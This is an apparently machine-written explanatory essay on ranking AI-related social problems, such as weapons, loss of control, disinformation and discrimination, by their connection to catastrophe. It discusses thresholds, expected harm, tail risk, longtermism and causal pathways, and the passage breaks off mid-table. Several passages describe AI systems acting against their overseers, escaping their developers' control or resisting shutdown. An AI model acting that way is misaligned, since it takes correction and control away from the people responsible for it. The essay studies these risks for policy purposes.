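# Ranking AI-related social problems by their connection to catastrophic and extreme risk

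## What is ranked, and what counts as a catastrophe

General-purpose AI models are models that people can use for many tasks, such as writing, programming, research or running other software. Researchers, governments and the companies that build these models link them to many social problems, meaning harms or strains on society that AI causes or worsens. These range from discrimination and job loss to cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, while others seem to have little to do with one. Ranking them by that connection means asking which ones could contribute, how they would do so, and how anyone would know.

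The question is practical because governments and companies have limited money, staff and law-making time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites two pieces of standard advice. The US standards institute NIST says organisations have to triage, since resources are finite and risks differ in severity. The international standard ISO 31000 recommends weighting the harm a risk would do by its likelihood and dividing effort in proportion. Both depend on rough estimates of each risk's size and likelihood, which are hard to make for events that have never happened.

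A problem can be important even if its connection to catastrophe is weak. Discrimination in hiring, for example, harms people whether or not it leads to anything larger, and a government may have good reasons to deal with it first.

### One model, many problems

Ranking is harder for general-purpose AI than for a technology with a single use. As Saeri and colleagues observe, the same model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. A developer that filters what goes into the model, or guards the model file against theft, may therefore lower several risks at once, so it makes little sense to give each problem a separate budget. The ranking also depends on the setting, because a technical failure that is negligible in one sector can be catastrophic in another.

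There are also many problems to rank. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database based at MIT, collects the risks named in published lists of AI risks. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Of these, 1,506 (87%) are grouped under seven broad domains and 24 narrower kinds. The rest lacked the necessary detail or did not describe a risk.

This work is useful partly because it clarifies terms that different lists use differently. One list uses "privacy" to mean that a model may leak personal details from its training data, and another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance. Most lists are also incomplete. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 kinds, and the narrowest covers one.

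But the repository lists risks without ranking them. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Their counts measure what framework writers chose to discuss. More than 75% of the documents discuss social, economic and environmental harm, and 7% discuss risks from interactions among many AI systems, but these figures don't show which is more dangerous. The total number of risks also grows as new frameworks are published. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and, with them, about 200 risk categories.

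The count of 24 kinds of risk depends on how the risks are sorted. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, lists 13 categories alphabetically and does not assess whether any of them is plausible. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks in the same way.

### Pathways

Ranking the problems in an inventory requires explaining how each one could lead to a catastrophe. A pathway is a chain of causes from an AI capability or a social problem to a catastrophe. On a direct pathway, the AI-related event itself causes the mass harm, as when someone uses a model to design a pathogen and releases it, and many people die.

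On an indirect pathway, a social problem makes some other catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. Suppose years of AI-generated falsehoods leave much of a population unwilling to believe health authorities, and a natural pandemic then kills far more people than it otherwise would. The falsehoods were a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe without being one itself. Indirect pathways matter a good deal here because, according to *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, large-scale social harms from AI tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source.

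Almost anything can be connected to a catastrophe if indirect pathways can be any length. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of somebody helping a stranger across the road, which slightly changes which people are later born and leads, a century on, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Most people would hesitate to call helping the stranger a catastrophe. One remedy Greaves considers is to require that the causal chain be reasonably predictable, or that it hold up under small changes in the starting conditions.

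The same requirement suits pathways from social problems to catastrophe. People should be able to foresee the steps, and the chain of events should still lead to catastrophe if some of the details turned out differently. We learn very little about a problem from the fact that such a chain is conceivable, since we can conceive of one for any problem.

### Where the bar lies

A catastrophe is harm above a stated high threshold of deaths, losses or lasting damage to society. The threshold differs enormously between sources. California set one in law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). OpenAI uses two, one in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's own rules for its models' most dangerous capabilities, and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026),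 which explains how the company meets legal requirements. Saeri and colleagues needed a threshold for their Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Greaves discusses the highest threshold, existential catastrophe.

| Source | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, text from AGORA | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident of one of three listed kinds |
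| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale harm to, e.g., democratic norms also qualifies |
| Greaves on existential catastrophe | Premature extinction, or something about as bad | No figure | Most of the loss falls on the long-term future |

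In every row that has a money figure, either the human harm or the financial harm is enough by itself.

The California law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its three kinds of incident are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although OpenAI's governance framework mentions only fatalities when it gives the figure of 50. The law excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form. That exclusion is in effect a test of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it.

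An earlier draft of the bill set a different threshold, more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework that it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". (The framework calls these outcomes "severe harm", and the company says its other safety measures also cover lesser harms.) These figures date from April 2025 and may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1 the company was still using the framework to rate the hacking ability of a new model, Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

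Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. Pilot tests showed that this was too low, because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year and would have counted as catastrophes before the survey began. They raised the threshold to $100 billion, which is closer to what other research on global catastrophes uses. This left a gap in their scale, because the level below, "severe", still ended at $10 billion.

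These differences can change how a single cyberattack is classified. If an AI model, acting without human supervision, broke into industrial systems and destroyed $50 billion worth of property without hurting anyone, California's law would count the attack as a catastrophe, since the damage is fifty times the law's threshold. The Preparedness Framework would not, because its threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. In the Delphi study, the damage would fall in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". If a human hacker had directed the model throughout, the California law's cyberattack clause would not cover the attack either, even though the damage would be the same.

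The thresholds do not form a single scale of severity. If a regime used AI to take lasting control of the whole world with little bloodshed and little economic damage, OpenAI's figures for deaths and dollars would not capture the harm. The Delphi study would count it, since it lists "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of catastrophic harm. If the regime proved permanent, it could also be an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues concede that their measures may not match, because such a lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

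The form of a threshold can also exclude a harm regardless of the evidence. California's definition requires a single incident, so it excludes job losses spread over ten years, however large they become. The EU's AI Act instead defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or through harm to, for example, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Slow harms can fit that definition, but it gives no number for how large they have to be.

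Any probability of catastrophe also depends on the threshold used. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at 1 million deaths, while an earlier forecasting study required 800 million, and they give this as one reason the earlier probabilities were so much lower.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves finds a definition based on extinction alone both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the concern. It is too narrow because some outcomes that humanity survives seem about as bad. These include a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, a permanent worldwide tyranny, and climate change so extreme that the Earth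 can support far fewer people from then on.

Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as, roughly, any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition only works if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers dispute that, for instance those who give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness.

If the definition of an existential catastrophe depends on how things actually turn out, nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover can be certain that it was one, because the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, meaning how much worse the event makes the future look given the evidence and the probabilities. Greaves also suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that a loss of humanity's "potential", properly understood, is a loss of expected value.

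Extreme risk is the possibility of a catastrophe or an existential catastrophe. The two need separate treatment because there may be quite good evidence for a pathway to 100,000 deaths even when no one can show how it would lead on to extinction.

### Seven problems

The ranking covers seven problems because twenty-four kinds of risk are too many to examine using every type of evidence. The seven come from five of the MIT repository's seven domains, and they range from sudden attacks to changes that take decades.

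- AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks: people use AI to write malware, find and exploit flaws in software, or develop biological, chemical and other weapons.
- Loss of human control: an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot reliably correct it or shut it down.
- False information and manipulation: AI systems produce falsehoods by mistake, and people also use them to deceive or sway others on purpose. Over time a society may lose its shared sense of what is true.
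- Concentration of power: the companies, states or small groups that control powerful AI gain economic, political or military power over everyone else.
- Job loss and inequality: AI replaces paid work or makes it worse, and the gains and losses fall unevenly.
- Discrimination: AI systems treat people differently because of race, gender or similar characteristics, or work less well for some groups than for others.
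- Environmental burden: data centres consume energy, and the production of AI hardware uses materials and causes emissions.

These seven overlap. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen belongs under weapons, while a model that tried to make one against its developer's wishes would belong under loss of control. The repository has an additional kind, "dangerous capabilities", that overlaps with both. It covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could do mass harm through misuse, through a model's own conflicting goals or by accident. The repository also lists competition between AI developers and the failure of governments to keep up with them. Both are conditions under which people build and use AI, so they bear on several of the seven.

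## Whether extreme risk should decide the order

Ranking these seven problems by the harm they do today would probably produce a different order from ranking them by their connection to catastrophe. The case for ranking by catastrophe starts from expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A rare event can have a larger expected harm than a common one if it is severe enough.

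In an invented example, problem A kills 1,000 people every year, while problem B has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 5 million and otherwise kills nobody. B's expected harm is 0.001 × 5,000,000 = 5,000 deaths a year, five times A's, so B ranks first. The two would tie if the chance were 0.02%, and if it is really 0.01%, B's expected harm falls to 500 deaths a year and A ranks first.

Experience would be a poor guide to B. Even at the higher probability, there is a 95% chance that B would not happen at all in fifty years, and A would kill 50,000 people in that time. Anyone who then ranked the two by recorded deaths would almost certainly put A first.

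The mathematician Timothy Gowers applies the same arithmetic to AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers doesn't know how large the risk is, but thinks the stakes justify having more people work on it.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, turns the idea into a safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. A government can use the rule to decide which risks to look into, but the rule doesn't automatically put them at the top of the list. A yearly chance of one in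 10 million of killing all 8 billion people comes to 800 expected deaths a year, fewer than problem A causes.

### How much of the harm lies in the tail

Problem B comes in only one size, but the harm from most real problems varies. A cyberattack can interrupt one company's work for an afternoon or shut down a country's hospitals. How much the extreme cases should affect the ranking depends on their share of the expected harm. That share depends on the probability and size of outcomes in the tail, the rare and very harmful end of the range.

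Analysts often describe heavy-tailed harms with a Pareto distribution, which has a minimum size m and an exponent a. The chance that an event is larger than x is (m/x)^a. A small exponent means a heavy tail, because the chance of a large event falls slowly as the size grows. If a is above 1, the average event size is am/(a − 1).

To find how much of the expected harm comes from events larger than some size L, weight every size above L by its probability, add up the results, and divide by the same sum for all sizes. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* works this out for the share of a country's wealth that the richest people hold, and the same formula gives the share of harm:

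share of expected harm above L = (L/m)^(1 − a)

The table shows the result for four exponents, assuming the smallest event kills one person and L is a million deaths, the threshold Saeri and colleagues used for a catastrophe. The last column leaves out events that would kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive.

| Exponent a | How many events exceed a million deaths | Their share of expected harm | Their share if no event can exceed 8 billion deaths |
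|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a trillion | One millionth | One millionth |
| 1.2 | 1 in 16 million | 6% | 5% |
| 1.05 | 1 in 2 million | 50% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 63,000 | Average is infinite | 84% |

If a is 2, someone ranking problems can ignore the tail. If a is 1.05, the worst one in 2 million events accounts for half of the expected harm, or about a quarter if harm is capped at the size of the human population. Without that cap, a small increase in a, from 1.05 to 1.2, cuts the tail's share from a half to about a sixteenth.

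When the exponent is 1 or below, the formula no longer applies because the average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls such distributions "extremely heavy-tailed". The average of the recorded events never stabilizes. It can stay modest for a long time and then jump when one enormous event occurs, and nearly all the harm comes from events in the tail.

Even two thousand years of history, taken at face value, make war look less deadly than it is. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The tail was so heavy that the average seemed infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. They therefore transformed the data to remove this ceiling, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. They estimated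 that the true average was at least 1.5 times the average of the wars on record.

A short record has too few events to estimate the exponent a precisely. Even if harms follow a Pareto distribution exactly, an estimate of a from 100 events has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to reliably tell 1.05 from 1.2. The record will also usually lack the events that matter most. If a is 1.05, the chance that 10,000 recorded events include even one that killed more than a million people is only about 0.5%.

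Averaging the record directly is even harder. According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), a distribution with a tail exponent of about 1.14 requires over a billion more observations than a bell curve to give an equally reliable average. Quiet periods are also weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Simulations in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) suggest that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck.

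The record for AI is far shorter than for war. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes the "dearth of empirical data" and uses theory to study how sudden jumps in an AI system might produce heavy-tailed outcomes. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI whose authors include insurers, think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 a typical example was a chatbot that made up a refund policy, and by 2025 there were lawsuits over deaths. They also point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many users at once. These are reasons to suspect a heavy tail, but they don't provide an exponent that could be used to rank the problems.

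### What an extra dollar can do

Expected harm measures how bad a problem is. A government or donor deciding where to spend also wants to know how much good the next dollar will do, and a smaller problem can come out ahead on that measure. The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, explains the usual method in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three parts:

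- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability, which others call tractability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets now.

If doubling a budget of R dollars would solve a fraction s of the problem, each extra dollar solves roughly s/R of it. So:

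good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability ÷ resources already spent

To continue the invented example, suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on problem B and $20 million a year on problem A, and that doubling either budget would prevent 1% of that problem's expected deaths. Doubling B's budget would prevent 50 deaths at $20 million each, and doubling A's would prevent 10 deaths at $2 million each. The added money would therefore prevent ten times as many deaths per dollar on A, even though B is five times as large a problem.

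Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy that first developed the framework, gives a real example of this in *Strategic Cause Selection*. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money. If doubling the research budget for either disease would solve the same fraction of each problem, a dollar would do about 12 times as much good on tuberculosis.

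80,000 Hours would treat a factor of 12 as a close call. Its scoring system adds two points for every factor of ten, so a factor of 12 is worth just over two points. It is reasonably confident in a difference only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. Scores sometimes differ by enough to imply that one problem is 10,000 times more worthwhile than another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe that real differences are so large.

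Solvability is usually the hardest part to score because it involves predicting what future work will achieve. Coefficient Giving now puts somewhat less weight on it than in its early years, and significantly more on scale. Narrow problems also tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it. The same effect can distort comparisons of the seven AI problems, since "weapons and cyberattacks" is a broader heading than bias in one company's hiring software.

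The framework therefore limits what a ranking by extreme risk can decide, because such a ranking covers only part of a problem's scale. The problem with the clearest pathway to catastrophe of all seven could still be a poor use of the next dollar if others already spend heavily on it or nobody knows what would help.

### Future generations

Scale also depends on whose lives count. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by 1% scores the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The charity takes a longtermist view, which judges a problem mainly by what it means for future generations, and it tells readers with other values to define scale differently.

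The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than a war that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that would have followed. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of how many lives that could be. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

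If this is right, existential catastrophe should dominate the ranking. Loss of human control and permanent tyranny would rank far above any disaster humanity could recover from, however many people it killed.

Thorstad accepts the value of future lives for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. One problem is that Bostrom's reduction in risk, which looks small, applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, so Bostrom's reduction would require making every century about 100,000 times safer than they think this one is.

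In *High risk, low reward*, also from 2023, Thorstad uses a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of its existence from the start of the century onwards is v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which doesn't depend on r. When risk is high, the same fractional reduction removes more danger this century, but there is less future to save because something else will probably end it soon.

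On this model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life. That is an enormous amount but not an astronomical one, and Thorstad allows that such work may be valuable. But any one project may reduce the risk only minutely. If a project lowered it by a trillionth, lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Removing one danger can also do much less good when others remain. Thorstad reworks an estimate of the cost per year of life saved by a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One version of the original estimate gave $18 to $50. Adding a 20% risk per century of extinction from all causes raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. With a background risk of 1% per century, the original figures hardly change.

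The result changes a great deal if risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to somebody with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend almost anything on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, there is little hope either way and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

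Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will end the dangerous period, but sets aside in a footnote the argument that AI might end it, for example by putting one body in charge of managing all the other risks. That argument is the part of the dispute that matters most for AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that building superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity goes through once, unlike an asteroid strike, which can happen in any century. It estimates a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

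Even a 10% chance of the outcome worth 160 centuries is worth 16 centuries. But the author called the 10% a subjective judgement when a reader asked why it was not 0.5% or 50%. At 0.5%, the chance would be worth less than one century.

The longtermist argument therefore mainly affects how far existential catastrophe should rank above other catastrophes. Concern about catastrophe is justified without it, because the 5,000 expected deaths from problem B and Gowers's eight million lives are those of people living at the time.

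### Uncertain and tiny probabilities

A tenfold error in one number was enough to reverse the order of problems A and B. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think expected value is least reliable in cases like this, where probabilities are low and poorly known. A figure such as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 can make a personal judgement look like a scientific result.

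People can disagree widely about the risk of even a machine they built themselves. Price recounts that NASA's management put the chance of a catastrophic Space Shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. Price argues that under such uncertainty, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe, because wrongly dismissing one does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. Emergency room doctors apply the same reasoning when they admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack.

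Price's reply is a good reason to keep uncertain catastrophes on the list, but it doesn't establish where they rank. If the chance of problem B could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%, A and B should go in the same tier. The objection limits the ranking to broad tiers, but it doesn't refute the principle that extreme risk should decide the order.

Very small probabilities raise a different difficulty, because a large enough outcome can make up for almost any improbability. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the expected value of handing over the wallet is still enormous. Bostrom has used a possible future population of 10^54 in a similar calculation, where a tiny reduction in risk outweighs saving a billion people alive today.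 Letting such improbable outcomes control a decision is known as fanaticism.

Those who put AI risk first usually answer that its probability is not nearly so small. Cremer and Kemp reply that this answer works for AI if the estimates are trustworthy, but gives no guidance on speculative risks in general. They suggest a threshold of plausibility, though they grant there are good reasons to defend fanaticism.

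A threshold would fit with the earlier requirement that people be able to foresee the steps of a pathway. But it should apply to the whole problem, because otherwise an analyst could split one serious risk into a hundred detailed scenarios and discard each as too unlikely. With that condition, this objection too only limits the ranking, by excluding pathways that nobody can make plausible.

### People harmed now

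When an employer's software rejects someone because of race, that person has a complaint against the employer, and the complaint is no weaker because a pandemic would be worse. Thorstad lists some of the ways philosophers defend this view. Some argue that people have rights that others may not set aside for a better overall outcome. Others doubt that many small claims can together outweigh one strong claim. Still others give priority to present duties, such as making up for past wrongs.

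Defenders of the ranking can reply that the victims of a catastrophe have rights too, and that they would include many of the people who suffer discrimination today. This reply is strong if the catastrophe is likely, but weaker if each person's risk is small. At the higher probability, an average person's yearly risk of death from problem B is less than one in a million. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time could reasonably put the rejected job applicant first, even though B has thousands of expected deaths.

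Thorstad raises another difficulty for the objection. Longtermists have estimated that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved in expectation, compared with about $5,000 per life saved with malaria nets. If estimates like these are right, it is hard to insist that rights or present duties always come first. Thorstad thinks these moral objections are much more persuasive when combined with doubts about the estimates.

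In the strict form of the objection from rights, no amount of expected harm can justify leaving an injustice in place, so expected harm cannot set the order. Under a milder version, a government would guarantee everyone certain protections, such as a remedy for discrimination, and then let extreme risk guide the rest of its budget. The milder version is easier to adopt, since laws against discrimination and safety rules for powerful models do not always draw on the same staff or money.

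Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) object on grounds of urgency, in reply to a public statement by AI scientists and executives that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They grant that AI may have made extinction more likely, but they think most of the signatories believe that runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance nobody can predict. They argue that AI already does concentrated harm and is sure to worsen inequality, and that societies can act on these problems now. They add that if a society fails to deal with present risks, there is little reason to be confident that it will manage future ones.

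Price, answering an editorial in *Nature* along similar lines, sees no need to choose. Money and time are limited, but rules for AI have to deal with both kinds of risk, and decisions made early may restrict what people can do later. (Lazar and colleagues also suspect that a focus on rogue AI makes more likely dangers worse, which is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.)

Part of the argument from urgency has weakened since 2023. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. This makes it harder to treat all extreme risks from AI as distant. But it also supports another point Lazar and colleagues made, that a person using AI could do great harm long before an AI system did so on its own.

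Their argument applies only against a ranking that puts extinction by rogue AI first because it is the worst outcome, not against a ranking by catastrophe that also considers timing. The second kind might well put deliberate misuse above loss of control, because misuse could come sooner.

### Who chooses the assumptions

Every ranking of this kind needs somebody to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much the future matters. Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unusual group has made those decisions. In their account, the dominant approach to existential risk combines three beliefs:

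- transhumanism, which sees great value in humans developing into more capable beings
- total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being
- strong longtermism, on which effects on the far future can outweigh everything else

They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. The main research centres are in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for a disproportionate share of the work.

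These beliefs can affect the ranking without appearing in it. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but without major technological progress, is an existential catastrophe, just as nuclear extinction is. Most people would probably find that strange, but anyone who adopts the definition has accepted it before comparing any problems. Vaguer definitions, such as the loss of humanity's "potential", may make the same values harder to notice.

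Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do serious harm themselves. Governments have often used threats to justify emergency powers and then kept those powers. Bostrom has discussed a system in which every citizen would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities could stop anyone about to use a civilisation-ending technology. A ranking that puts one danger above everything else can make such proposals look reasonable, even though they would worsen another of the seven problems, the concentration of power.

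Cremer and Kemp propose to separate two questions: how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Researchers would study the first and state their assumptions openly. Ordinary citizens would deliberate on the second, for instance in citizens' assemblies, and would approve or reject the resulting policies. They expect diverse groups to make better judgements as well as fairer ones, though evidence from problem-solving models and existing assemblies may not apply to events that have never happened.

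A defender of the ranking can accept much of this. A threshold of a million deaths doesn't depend on transhumanism or longtermism, and Cremer and Kemp themselves assume that most people would want to avoid extinction. Ranking by present harm involves value judgements too, since someone has to decide how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one death. A democratic process wouldn't necessarily move catastrophe down the list either. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that citizens are often more cautious about risk than their governments.

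Future people are harder to include because they can't take part. Citizens' assemblies or official commissioners could speak for them, a partial answer that Thorstad mentions in *High risk, low reward*. Living people would still decide how much weight those representatives get.

Under the democratic objection, problems should not be ranked by lost future value if a few experts have chosen what makes the future valuable, but they can be ranked by deaths or lasting social damage if the public can see and change the assumptions.

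## Tracing how a social problem could lead to catastrophe

Sorting problems into even broad tiers requires estimating how much each one adds to the risk of catastrophe. There are too few AI disasters on record to judge this from how often they happen, so researchers use causal analysis. They list the steps by which a problem could lead to a catastrophe, then assess how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. People who disagree about the result can at least find the step they disagree about.

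### Risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Toby Ord set out the idea of a risk factor, which he took partly from public health. Health researchers sort deaths by disease, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, because smoking contributes to several diseases without being one itself. Similarly, a war between great powers might not end civilisation, but it could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that would.

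Ord measures a factor by comparing two probabilities. If X is an existential catastrophe:

contribution of the factor = P(X with the factor at its present level) − P(X with the factor at its lowest achievable level)

Ord thinks removing the chance of a great-power war might cut the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century by as much as a tenth. At a tenth, such a war would contribute 1/6 × 1/10, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than Ord's estimate for all natural dangers combined, including asteroids and volcanoes. The formula works just as well for a lower threshold, such as a million deaths.

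For a problem like job loss, the "lowest achievable" level is above zero. No government could prevent all job losses, and few would want to, since some automation makes people better off. If policy could only reduce job losses slightly, their contribution would be small on this measure even if they were dangerous.

Contributions also overlap. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if there is a war and both sides have nuclear weapons. Removing either the war or the weapons would prevent it, so the formula assigns the whole risk to each. The formula can be used to compare two factors, but their contributions may add up to more than the total risk.

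Some factors raise the risk over part of their range and lower it elsewhere. A long economic slump might make states less willing to cooperate, while very fast growth might speed up dangerous technology. Ord allows for variables like this.

### Links from present-day AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied Ord's idea to AI systems that already existed or that developers had a clear way to build. They wanted to show that AI could lead to existential catastrophe without being as capable as a human. Their diagram has AI on the left, its effects on society in the middle and the sources of existential risk on the right, joined by arrows for each kind of cause.

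Many of the arrows start from relations between states. If two states race to build AI, both may skip safety work, which makes it more likely that one builds a system nobody can control. The race also draws money and attention away from other dangers. If the rivalry turns into war, either side might use nuclear or biological weapons.

The arrow from companies is less direct. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Companies with that much power can lobby against rules they dislike, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reason that this could make governments worse at dealing with any serious danger. Another arrow runs from AI surveillance to a repressive regime that could last indefinitely.

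The other half of the diagram concerns access to information. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and they tune it to hold attention, which favours posts that make people angry. As voters become more polarised, politicians become less willing to compromise and find it harder to pass laws against serious dangers. In a pandemic, people who believe false claims may refuse masks or vaccines. Cyberattacks get only one arrow, because they are judged to matter mainly by worsening relations between states.

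AI can lead directly to a source of risk in two ways. Someone could use it to help engineer a pathogen, and the computers that train AI models cause carbon emissions.

An arrow tells us little about the size of an effect, as the one for emissions shows. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the world's yearly emissions. Training runs have grown enormously since then, but a more recent figure is still modest. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that the 200 leading digital companies together account for 0.8% of energy-related emissions. Even if AI caused all of that 0.8%, eliminating it would leave more than 99% of energy-related emissions.

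Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the arrows for a rough comparison. By their count, tension between states acts on five of six sources of risk and surveillance on only one, so they suggest that research should look more closely at tension between states. They rightly call such conclusions "speculative at best". One strong link can outweigh five weak ones, and the link from surveillance to lasting tyranny is unusually direct.

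Their diagram has no arrows from discrimination or job loss. They say it is not exhaustive, so the missing arrows are only weak evidence that no such pathway exists. They also left out most of AI's benefits, so the diagram doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall. For instance, AI can help defenders detect cyberattacks as well as help attackers carry them out.

### Direct and gradual pathways

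Chin asks seven questions about each risk:

- Does anyone intend the harm?
- Does it happen because the AI works well or because it fails?
- Do people act, or AI systems, or both?
- Does one agent cause it, or the interaction of many?
- Do the steps follow in a line, or are there feedback loops?
- Does the harm stay with those involved or reach outsiders?
- Is it an immediate effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect?

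Chin then answers these questions for six risks that researchers often describe as catastrophic. The table gives the four answers that separate the risks most clearly. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk | Intended? | Agents | Steps | Order of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | One | Linear | First |
| Cyberattack | Yes | One | Linear | First |
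| Sudden loss of control | Varies | One | Linear | First |
| Gradual loss of control | No | Many | Feedback loops | First, or varies |
| Environmental harm | No | Varies | Linear | First |
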